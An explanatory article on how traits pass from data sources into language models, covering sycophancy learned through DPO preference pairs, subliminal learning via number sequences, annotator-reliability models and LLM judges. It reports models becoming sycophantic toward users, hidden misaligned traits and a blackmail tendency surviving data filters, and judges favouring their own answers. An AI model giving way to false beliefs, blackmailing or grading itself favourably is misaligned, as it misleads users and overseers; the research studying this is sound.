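The log-ratio follows from the way DPO interprets labels. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, and let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be their probabilities of giving answer y to the prompt. Someone sees two answers, y₁ and y₂, and has to work out which one C wrote. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds that it was y₁ is

ln(p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)) − ln(p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂))

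DPO assumes that each answer has a reward r(y), and that the log-odds of y₁ being the chosen answer are r(y₁) − r(y₂). The reward that best explains the labels is therefore

r(y) = ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))

An answer earns a high reward for being more typical of C than of R, whatever its quality. DPO's implicit reward is

r(y) = β × ln(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))

where π_θ is the student's probability, π_ref is its probability before training, and β controls how far the student may move. Setting the two rewards equal shows that the student should multiply its original probability for each answer by (p_C(y)/p_R(y)) raised to the power 1/β, and then rescale. If C gives way 22 times as often as R, giving way earns a reward of about ln 22, or 3.1.

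The derivation covers only prompts like those in the training data, which contained almost no conversations of this kind. Blank and colleagues use the ratio of sycophancy rates as an approximation. Their experiments suggest, though the algebra does not guarantee, that the student extends the preference for C's behaviour to situations absent from its training data.

### The search for guilty examples

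If a few thousand pairs had taught the student to give way, a developer could delete them. The researchers looked for such pairs in several ways.

The analysis started with multi-turn conversations, which make up 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs. Only 11 of these involved a user correcting a fact. In those 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the chosen one was simply better.

Next, a language model that wasn't shown the labels rated how far each answer endorsed the user's views. About 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones showed agreement. When exactly one answer endorsed a false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Someone who read these pairs would expect them to make a student less sycophantic.

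The third attempt used a filter from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The filter represents a change in behaviour as the difference between a model's internal activations on answers given before and after DPO. It computes the same difference between the chosen and rejected answers of each training pair, then ranks the pairs by how closely this difference matches the first in direction. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the student, but its sycophancy did not fall.

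Finally, they tried to collect the most sycophantic pairs instead of removing them. They used *logit-linear selection*, a method from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It scores a pair by how much an instruction s makes a model favour the chosen answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻:

score = [ln p(y⁺ | x, s) − ln p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [ln p(y⁺ | x) − ln p(y⁻ | x)]

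The instruction here told the model to yield to social pressure. With Olmo's own training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. With other settings, the difference was less than three percentage points.

Both tools had worked elsewhere. The selection method produced a more sycophantic student from an older preference dataset, Tulu 2.5. Goodfire's filter had reduced a different fault in OLMo 2, which after DPO complied with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs cut this behaviour by 63%. A reader could have found many of those pairs, because in them the chosen answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer declined. But dropping everything written by the four worst of the 20 models that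 generated the data cut the behaviour more, by 84%.

### What "diffused" means

Blank and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy signal is spread across the dataset, with many pairs each contributing a little and no small group responsible. A simple calculation shows why filtering fails in this case. Suppose every pair pushes the student towards giving way by 0.01 units, and each measurement of a pair's push has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One measurement then gets the direction right only 50.4% of the time. Ranking the pairs by these measurements sorts only the errors, so removing the top 60,000 is no better than removing 60,000 at random. But the average of 75,000 measurements has a standard error of only 0.0037, small enough to reveal the push. Training also adds up the pushes from all the pairs.

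The trait did grow gradually when the researchers trained students on random samples of the size-labelled pairs.

| Size-labelled pairs | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

It took about 75,000 pairs to make a model as sycophantic as the one trained on the full mixture. The paper infers that a developer could delete over 70% of the data without reducing sycophancy, though this holds only if all the remaining data is size-labelled.

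Random samples cannot prove that a trait is spread across the data rather than carried by a few examples. If one pair in a hundred carried it, a random sample of 75,000 would contain about 750 carriers, and the trait would still get stronger as the sample grew. The failure of two methods for finding carriers is better evidence, but there could still be carriers that neither method can detect.

The authors also acknowledge that they studied only the Olmo and Tülu families, trained students of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured one kind of sycophancy, on factual multiple-choice questions. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the company's paper *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), reports that sycophancy was roughly unchanged overall after DPO. Its case studies mostly used the same Olmo data, but with Llama models. Sycophancy rose only in replies to nonsensical, profound-sounding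 questions about physics, where the student praised the user. Praising users is different from giving way to them, so both findings may be right. Goodfire also reports that it can predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen from a model's internal representations of the data (R² = 0.9), though it sells tools for this purpose. Some traits that readers miss may therefore be detectable before training.

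### A preference passed on through numbers

Olmo's preference data consisted of ordinary prose, which might contain clues that nobody thought to look for. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their co-authors had already found traits passing through data with almost no room for such clues. They called this *subliminal learning* in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat the main experiment:

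1. Instruct a model to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard every response that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student on the remaining sequences, starting from a copy of the same model without the instruction.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a model that never had the instruction.

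The filter leaves only lists of numbers such as "654, 823, 571", yet the student names owls more often than the control student does. The original team also passed on traits through code and chains of reasoning, and those traits included misalignment as well as harmless preferences.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 sequences. In their most striking example, the teacher preferred Donald Trump, and its student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But three of the ten animal preferences made the Qwen student less likely to name the animal. Gemma 3 4B acquired preferences more weakly than Qwen, and Ministral 8B hardly at all.

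The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the sequences of a panda-loving teacher from those of the control. Its AUROC was 0.53, where guessing would give 0.50, so an inspector would learn almost nothing about the teacher's preference from a single sequence. By comparison, the formatting clues that Curci and colleagues measured in size-labelled pairs gave an AUROC of 0.83 or more.

How strongly a preference passes from teacher to student also depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When training could change all of a student's parameters, the student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. Another student was trained through a *low-rank adapter*, which restricts training to a small correction to each of the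 model's weight matrices. With the most restrictive adapter, the student named cats 87% of the time.

When Feng and colleagues used 500,000 sequences, students that could change all their parameters also acquired the preference strongly. This contradicts an earlier team's conclusion that subliminal learning was an artefact of training with adapters. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new sequences. A developer who finds a dataset safe with one training method therefore cannot assume that it is safe with another.

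### Why numbers can carry a preference

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain subliminal learning with an approximation to how language models assign probabilities:

ln p(y | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, y)

Here φ(s) is a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers that represents the instruction s, and ψ(x, y) is a list of the same length that represents the prompt x and the response y. Let v be φ for "love owls" minus φ for no instruction. The instruction then changes the log-probability of the response by about v · ψ(x, y).

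A model with the instruction tends to produce responses that the instruction makes more likely, so v · ψ(x, y) is positive on average, even for lists of numbers. Each list may add only a tiny amount. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, explain that fine-tuning shifts the student's default behaviour in the direction of the sum of the ψ vectors. The parts unrelated to owls point in many directions and partly cancel out, while the small parts along v add up. Eventually, the student behaves as if it had the instruction.

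If this account is right, a developer could pass on a trait without any teacher writing the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this by using their score to select pairs from existing preference data, with an instruction to answer in Spanish as the trait. The selected pairs contained no Spanish, but a student trained on them answered in Spanish. The same rule had selected all of these examples, so a selection rule can act as a source too.

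Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for a similar direction inside the models. They compared a teacher's internal activations with and without its instruction, and took the average difference as the direction that represents the preference. When they removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. When they added the direction to a model that had no instruction, students still acquired the preference from its numbers. In a test of 16 animals with Qwen, the direction did not produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either.

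### The role of a shared starting model

Cloud and his co-authors reported that the numbers experiment works only when teacher and student start from the same model. The directions suggest that this is because adding a preference for owls also shifts which numbers a model tends to produce, and the shift differs between models. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher can predict the numbers better by learning the same direction, which also gives it the preference for owls. In another model, the same numbers correspond to some other direction or to none. When Blank, Bhatia and colleagues added preference directions from Olmo 3 to an Olmo model, the model became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher had written.

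Hidden traits do sometimes pass between different models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models for preferences carried by numbers. They also describe a related effect called *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, a judge removes every answer that seems to reveal the preference, and the remaining answers still pass it to different models. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers that human readers could often identify. Pairs picked by logit-linear selection can also affect unrelated models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), selected pairs made several different students more sycophantic.

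Olmo learned its sycophancy from Qwen and Llama models, so this was not subliminal learning in the strict sense. The answers must have contained something, not yet identified, that affects models from different families similarly.

### Testing the source

A source can have a bad tendency even when every example from it looks clean, because a tendency too weak to notice in one answer can be strong across a hundred thousand. A developer who approves a dataset because every example passed inspection makes the atomistic error, which is the reverse of trusting each example because its source is good on average. Reading the examples more carefully will not correct this error.

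Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the source of the training responses. Some Gemini models doubt that the year is 2026 when they summarise recent documents. The researchers fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data. The model began to show this doubt when trained on responses written by the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original responses, which came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

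They then picked out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the doubt, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's removed it. The same happened with a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test, this time with 540 role-play prompts. The researchers suggest that when examples are filtered out, the student picks up related behaviour from the teacher's other responses, whereas another teacher's responses give it a different behaviour to learn. The two Gemini models had different starting points, which the team takes as evidence against strict subliminal learning. A third trait, distress under repeated criticism, depended little on the teacher.

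The easiest precaution is to test the teachers before using their answers. If Olmo's developers had measured Qwen3 32B and 0.6B on a thousand questions, they would have had warning of the sycophancy, which nothing in the pairs revealed. Blank, Ying and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates, or letting a judge choose between answers from a large pool of models. Testing protects only against traits that a developer thinks to measure. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents a broader method, which searches for a written description of what a whole dataset teaches. The method detected the hidden traits in the selected preference pairs.

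Testing the immediate teacher may also be more reliable than checking its history. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student taught the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge can pass its traits to a student through scores alone, without writing any of the data, though this happened only with some combinations of student, judge and trait.

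## Trusting labels because of who gave them

People label much of the data that trains language models, and a developer who cannot check every label often relies on what she knows about the annotator. The annotator may have a good record, belong to a group whose views the developer wants to represent, or have a doctorate in the subject. Accepting a label for one of these reasons is like accepting an answer because a strong model wrote it. But the developer can also use an annotator's record to decide how much weight their vote deserves when annotators disagree, instead of only to accept or reject their labels.

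### Weighing votes by record

The usual way to settle a disagreement between annotators is a majority vote, which treats them all as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an alternative for patient records, where several doctors may question the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates each doctor's error rates and the true answers together.

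It describes an annotator by a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives the chance of each label for each true answer. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with three annotators and two categories in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. The table below applies their numbers to invented annotators who label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, when 20% of the responses are really unsafe.

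| Annotator | Calls an unsafe response unsafe | Calls a safe response unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 40% |
| Ben | 65% | 30% |
| Carla | 90% | 20% |

Suppose Ana and Ben call a response unsafe and Carla calls it safe. For each possible truth, Bayes' rule multiplies how common it is by the chance that each annotator would have voted as they did:

unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

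The chance that the response is unsafe is 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators said it was. Ana and Ben, who labeled it unsafe, often raise false alarms, while Carla, who labeled it safe, rarely misses an unsafe response. Even if half of all responses were unsafe, the chance would be only 34%.

A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure. If someone calls 90% of responses unsafe whether or not they are, the matrix's columns for safe and unsafe responses are equal, so that person's labels give no information about which responses are unsafe. Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, as long as the method can tell which is which.

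In practice, the developer starts with only the labels. Dawid and Skene estimate everything else with the *expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm*:

1. Guess each item's true label, for instance from the share of annotators who voted for it.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each annotator gave each label to each kind of item. These counts give the confusion matrices and show how common each kind of item is.
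3. Apply Bayes' rule, as above, to improve the guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This looks circular, but the pattern of agreement between annotators really does contain information about their accuracy. Suppose that each annotator errs equally often on both kinds of item and that their errors are independent. Write c = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on a share A₁₂ of the items, then

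2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁ × c₂

This is the same relation that connected the size labels to GPT-4o's verdicts. Three annotators give three such equations in three unknowns, and the solution for the first annotator is

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1)/(2A₂₃ − 1)

If the three pairs of annotators agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of items, then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first annotator is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 60% for the third. If both categories are equally common, the odds that the first annotator is right when the other two outvote them are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5, which is a 60% chance.

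The equations also hold if all three annotators are worse than chance, because the square root can be negative. So the method only works if we assume that most annotators are trying to answer correctly and are able to. Passonneau and Carpenter write that with too many adversarial annotators, the model cannot separate the truth from the lies.

They tried the method on a difficult task, in which up to 25 online workers chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. The method assigned a confident label to most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. Collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. However, the confidence figures are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and when annotators share a misunderstanding, the model will assign high confidence to wrong labels.

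### When some items are harder

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that annotators behave consistently and that their errors are independent given the true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that, in this model, an annotator's response depends on the item only through its true label. The model therefore treats an annotator as equally likely to miss an obvious threat and a veiled one. This is a small ecological fallacy, because it applies a person's average accuracy to each of their labels.

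Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, addressed this in 2009 with GLAD, a model that also estimates how difficult each item is. It sets

chance of a correct label = 1/(1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. An annotator with α = 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2 and 60% of the time when β is 0.2. With α = 0.5, those figures are 73% and 52%. As items get harder, everyone approaches a coin toss. A negative α means that the annotator usually gives the opposite of the true label.

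Estimating difficulty makes annotators' records fairer. Without it, someone who happened to receive the hardest items would look careless, just as model B looked worse than model A because users had brought it most of the mathematics. The estimate doesn't directly decide which label wins. Every vote on an item has a weight of α times the same β, so if the two categories are equally common, the winner depends only on the annotators' abilities.

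In one simulation, half of 1,000 images were easy and every annotator labelled them correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of all the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%.

The bad annotators' success on easy images gives them too much influence over the labels of hard images. Over all the images, the good annotators are right 97.5% of the time and the bad ones 77%. The best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the odds that it is right, which gives 3.7 and 1.2, so one good annotator counts for about three bad ones. On the hard images alone, the weights should be 2.9 and 0.16, so one good annotator should count for about eighteen bad ones.

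Whitehill and colleagues also had 20 online workers judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting, a gain of ten photographs. The experts found enjoyment in only 58 of the 160, so answering "no" every time would have matched them on 64%. The researchers note that the task is hard even for certified experts, and some of GLAD's apparent errors may have been the experts' own.

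### Approval ratings

Estimating a confusion matrix takes many overlapping labels, but online marketplaces already keep a record of each worker's past work. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, launched in 2005, each worker had an approval rating, the share of their past work that customers had accepted. Many researchers admitted only workers rated above 95%. This screen worked well in the early 2010s, when only 2.6% of workers above that line failed any of three attention checks, compared with 33.9% of those below it.

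By 2024, screening workers by reputation was much less effective. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, asked people how far they agreed with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Attentive people who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, and most pairs were negatively correlated on two rival platforms, Connect and Prolific. Among 400 unscreened Mechanical Turk workers, 26 of the 27 pairs had a clear positive correlation, which can happen when many people give similar answers to every question. Among 600 workers with ratings above 95% and more than 500 completed tasks, 26 pairs again had a clear positive correlation.

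The rating was still informative. For the two statements about talking, the correlation was 0.46 among unscreened workers and 0.27 among highly rated ones. After Kay removed everyone who had answered too fast, repeated one answer too often or ignored simple instructions, two thirds of the pairs still had a clear positive correlation among the unscreened workers, compared with a quarter among the highly rated ones. But these checks removed 61% of the highly rated workers and only 47% of the others. Kay collected the two samples seven months apart, so some of these differences may reflect changes on the platform.

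Kay suspects that many highly rated workers were regularly careless but customers did not reject their work. If half of a worker's submissions are careless and customers reject one careless submission in twenty, the worker's rating is 97.5%. The rating depends on how closely customers check the work, and is meaningless if they stop checking. Concerned about the 95% rule, Hauser, Moss and colleagues had already evaluated a list of workers approved by the company CloudResearch (*Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, 2023).

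The same approval rating can also mean different things on different platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted longer passages from elsewhere, who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted to using a language model. These people made up 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk workers.

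Nobody knows how many of those people used a model, and some admissions may have been random clicks. Other estimates for Prolific are also higher. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants there reported using language models for open-ended questions. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of model use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were irrelevant or just "yes" or "no". On Prolific, they flagged nobody after simply asking people not to use AI.

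Workers who use the same chatbot cause a particular problem for methods that learn from agreement, because their errors are no longer independent. Suppose annotator 1 works honestly and is right 90% of the time, while annotators 2 and 3 both paste in the answers of a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. The honest annotator agrees with each of the others on 66% of items, and those two always agree with each other. The formula above then gives

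c₁² = 0.32 × 0.32/1

so the honest annotator appears to be right 66% of the time, and the same formula rates the other two as perfect. A developer who relied on these records would throw out the best labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's model for combining the labels of several language models that have different biases. The same caution applies there, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

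Amazon scheduled Mechanical Turk to close on 30 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. Developers who still use labels collected there may need to consider when the labels were made as well as the workers' ratings.

### What a demographic group predicts

Annotators can also disagree without anyone being careless or mistaken. Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of judgment, and earlier studies had found that this judgment varies with annotators' age, gender and other characteristics. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether those characteristics help predict how a person will label a comment, and connected the question to Robinson's argument. They write that white annotators may be more likely on average to call African-American Vernacular English toxic, but that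 this isn't necessarily true of every white annotator.

The researchers used 111,780 toxicity ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to 22,360 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated about 22 comments, and most comments had five ratings. They converted the five-point ratings to toxic or non-toxic, then trained three kinds of model to predict individual ratings.

The baseline used one shared language model to read the comments, followed by a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. The demographic version added a layer between the two, shared by everyone in a group, such as people aged 25 to 34. The last version kept the extra layers but assigned people to groups at random. This control shows whether any improvement comes from the demographic information or just from the larger model.

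The researchers ran this comparison separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. The table shows the results for gender, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Female | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

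None of the differences was statistically significant, for gender or any other characteristic. For most groups, the random assignment had the highest average score.

Kelley's formula suggests why. Suppose the rates at which people in the same group call comments toxic have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and two groups' averages differ by 3 points. A rate based on 22 ratings has a chance error of about 10 points, so the person's own ratings get a weight of about 0.7. Group membership then changes the estimate of that person's rate by only 0.9 points, compared with the full 3 points for someone with no ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly say that group identity may add little once a model has individuals' own annotations.

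A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), fine-tuned large language models to predict individuals' ratings from gender, age, race and education. Demographics again did not significantly improve predictions, but training on individuals' own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin.

None of this shows that groups agree on average. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes can serve as a starting estimate, and would expect them to help more if the comments were about those groups. They cite evidence, for example, that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators do. Their own data used a broad notion of toxicity, and they modeled only one characteristic at a time.

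A small difference between groups can also decide the labels in a dataset. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another would call a certain comment toxic, and the groups are equally large. The best way to guess a random person's label without knowing their group is to always guess "toxic", which is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the group raises this only to 57.5%. But if a panel of 101 people decides the label by majority vote, a panel from the first group will call the comment toxic about 98% of the time, and a panel from the second about 16% of the time. A developer who recruits from only one group will therefore get different labels depending on which group it is, even though membership is a poor guide to any one member's label. Group averages are the right figures to compare when deciding whom to recruit.

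### Expert answers

Expertise seems a better reason for trust, because it bears directly on whether a label is correct, but it matters how the developer knows that someone is an expert. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people and language models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Local students were right 80.8% of the time, while online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time. The samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers had already discarded 23 of 41 online workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for the students.

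Genuine experts make mistakes too. Specialists wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very difficult academic problems. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's developers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

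The error rate may be due more to how the developers selected questions than to the experts. They kept questions that leading models had failed, and a model fails any question with a wrong official answer unless it makes the same mistake. Suppose experts get 5% of their answers wrong and models solve 80% of the questions with correct official answers. Of every 1,000 submitted questions, 190 with correct answers and about 50 with wrong ones remain, so about 21% of the final set has wrong answers. An expert's usual accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers left after such a filter.

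*Humanity's Last Exam* is a test, so a wrong official answer only lowers the score of every model that gets the question right. In reinforcement learning, the same error would change the model. Suppose the official answer is wrong, and a model that attempts the question 16 times gets the right answer 14 times and makes the expert's mistake twice. Training then rewards the two wrong attempts and makes the 14 right ones less likely. If no attempt matches the official answer, a model trained by comparing attempts at the same question learns nothing from it. The harm is therefore greatest when the expert's mistake is easy to make.

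### Choosing a labeller for each item

If both people and models make mistakes, a developer can choose between them one item at a time. Suppose people label 75% of a dataset correctly and a model labels 80% correctly. On a fifth of the items, people are right 90% of the time and the model 60%. On the rest, people are right 71% of the time and the model 85%. Sending that fifth to people and everything else to the model gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 85% = 86% accuracy, which is better than either alone. Sending people a random fifth gives only 79%, so the benefit depends on knowing which items people label better.

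Miranda, Wang and colleagues developed a way to find such items in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). They collected human and model labels for about 10,000 preference pairs and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They then used the results to predict how well a new mixture would work from the features of its human-labeled pairs. The mixture they selected produced a better reward model than human labels or model labels alone. Human labels helped most with prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex aims.

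Whitehill and colleagues also suggested running GLAD as labels arrive, so that a developer can ask for another opinion only on items that are still uncertain. GLAD can estimate an automatic classifier's ability in the same way as a person's, so some of the annotators can be classifiers.

People may not label uncertain items better than models do, though. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used annotation tasks from 14 published papers. Where human annotators agreed less with each other, language models also agreed less with the humans, and by a similar amount. The researchers then had 165 online workers label some of the texts on which the models had agreed most or least. The workers disagreed more on the ambiguous texts, and they agreed with the original annotators less than the models did on both more and less reliable tasks. Disagreement among models is therefore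 a cheap way to find ambiguous items, but passing those items to a crowd worker may only replace one doubtful label with another. Some items may need clearer instructions before anyone can label them well.

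## Trusting a judge's verdict because it ranks models well

Researchers check *judges*, the language models that grade or compare responses, against people at two levels. At the *instance level*, they count how often the judge and a person pick the same response. At the *system level*, they average the judge's verdicts into a score for each model, rank the models by score, and compare that ranking with one based on human votes. A judge can rank models almost perfectly and still be wrong about many individual responses. A developer who trusts each verdict because the judge ranks models well commits the ecological fallacy, with the judge as the source.

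### How a poor judge becomes a good ranker

Suppose people would prefer model A's answer to model B's on 70% of prompts, and a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, whoever wrote it. The judge then picks A's answer on

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of prompts. That is only just over half, but the chance error in this figure shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

| Prompts | Judge ranks A above B | Any one verdict is right |
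|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 60% |
| 100 | 79% | 60% |
| 500 | 96% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 60% |

This works because the errors affect both models alike. Now take a judge that likes B's style. It picks the better answer 65% of the time when A wrote it and 95% of the time when B did. It is right on 74% of prompts, so it is a much better judge of single answers. But it picks A's answer on only

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 47%

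of prompts, so it tends to rank B first. With 1,000 prompts it reaches this wrong conclusion about 97% of the time, and with more prompts the mistake becomes more certain.

According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), if a judge treats every model alike, its scores are enough to identify the ranking when there are two score levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable, but not when there are three or more. Suppose bad, mediocre and excellent answers deserve 0, 1 and 2 points, and a judge gives them 0, 1.8 and 2 on average. A model whose answers are half bad and half excellent deserves an average of 1.0 and gets 1.0. A model whose answers are 10% bad and 90% mediocre deserves 0.9 but gets 1.62, so the judge ranks it above the better model.

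Some judges favour certain models, including themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges with expert annotators and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically scored their own answers and those of related models higher, even after allowing for quality. But some apparent self-preference has another cause. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that got a question wrong may prefer wrong answers to that question, whichever model wrote them. When they allowed for this, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

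A developer can use human labels to estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. But if the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, this correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*.

### The precedent from machine translation

Translation researchers found the same gap long before language models were used as judges. They use automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition that compares such metrics with human ratings. Its 2019 report on metrics was subtitled "Segment-level and strong MT systems pose big challenges", where a segment is usually one sentence.

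Averaging can make a metric correlate with quality far better across systems than across single sentences. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 among one system's sentences and 0.3 among systems' averages, and the metric's error on each sentence has a standard deviation of 3. The metric's correlation with quality is then only 0.33 for single sentences. Averaging over 2,000 sentences per system shrinks the error's standard deviation to 0.07, and the correlation across systems is 0.98.

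One or two very bad systems can also make correlations across systems look high. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recalculated the 2019 results without systems whose human scores were far from the median.

| Metric and language pair | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2, English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
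| BLEU, Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 scores a translation by comparing it directly with the original text. It correctly gave a low score to the worst of the 22 English–German systems, and this accounted for nearly all of its correlation with human ratings. Its scores for the 20 ordinary systems were unrelated to those ratings. An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is, as in Gujarati, where most metrics overrated a poor system.

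Researchers mostly use metrics to compare systems of similar quality. Mathur and colleagues found that a gain of one or two BLEU points, the size most papers reported, corresponded to a real improvement about half the time. Using a different metric as a check helped less than one might expect, because each of the five metrics they compared shared more than half its errors with all four others. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to how researchers validate language-model judges, and test the judges on models closer in ability.

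The judge that ranks translation systems best may not be the best at grading single sentences. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at evaluating whole systems, but older metrics that use a reference translation beat them on individual segments.

### Judges that rank language models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges on 63 models' answers to 500 prompts. Eight judges were reward models, and the rest were ten language models that each gave verdicts in four ways. The researchers compared each judge's ranking of the models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite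 orders. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.83, so it ordered about 91% of pairs as Chatbot Arena did. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.82.

Judges with higher accuracy on single comparisons did not always rank models better. One reason is what Gera and colleagues call *decisiveness*. When people preferred the stronger model's answer about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. On at least a tenth of all prompts, such a judge must pick the stronger model's answer where people picked the weaker model's. But more decisive judges tended to produce better rankings (r = 0.55).

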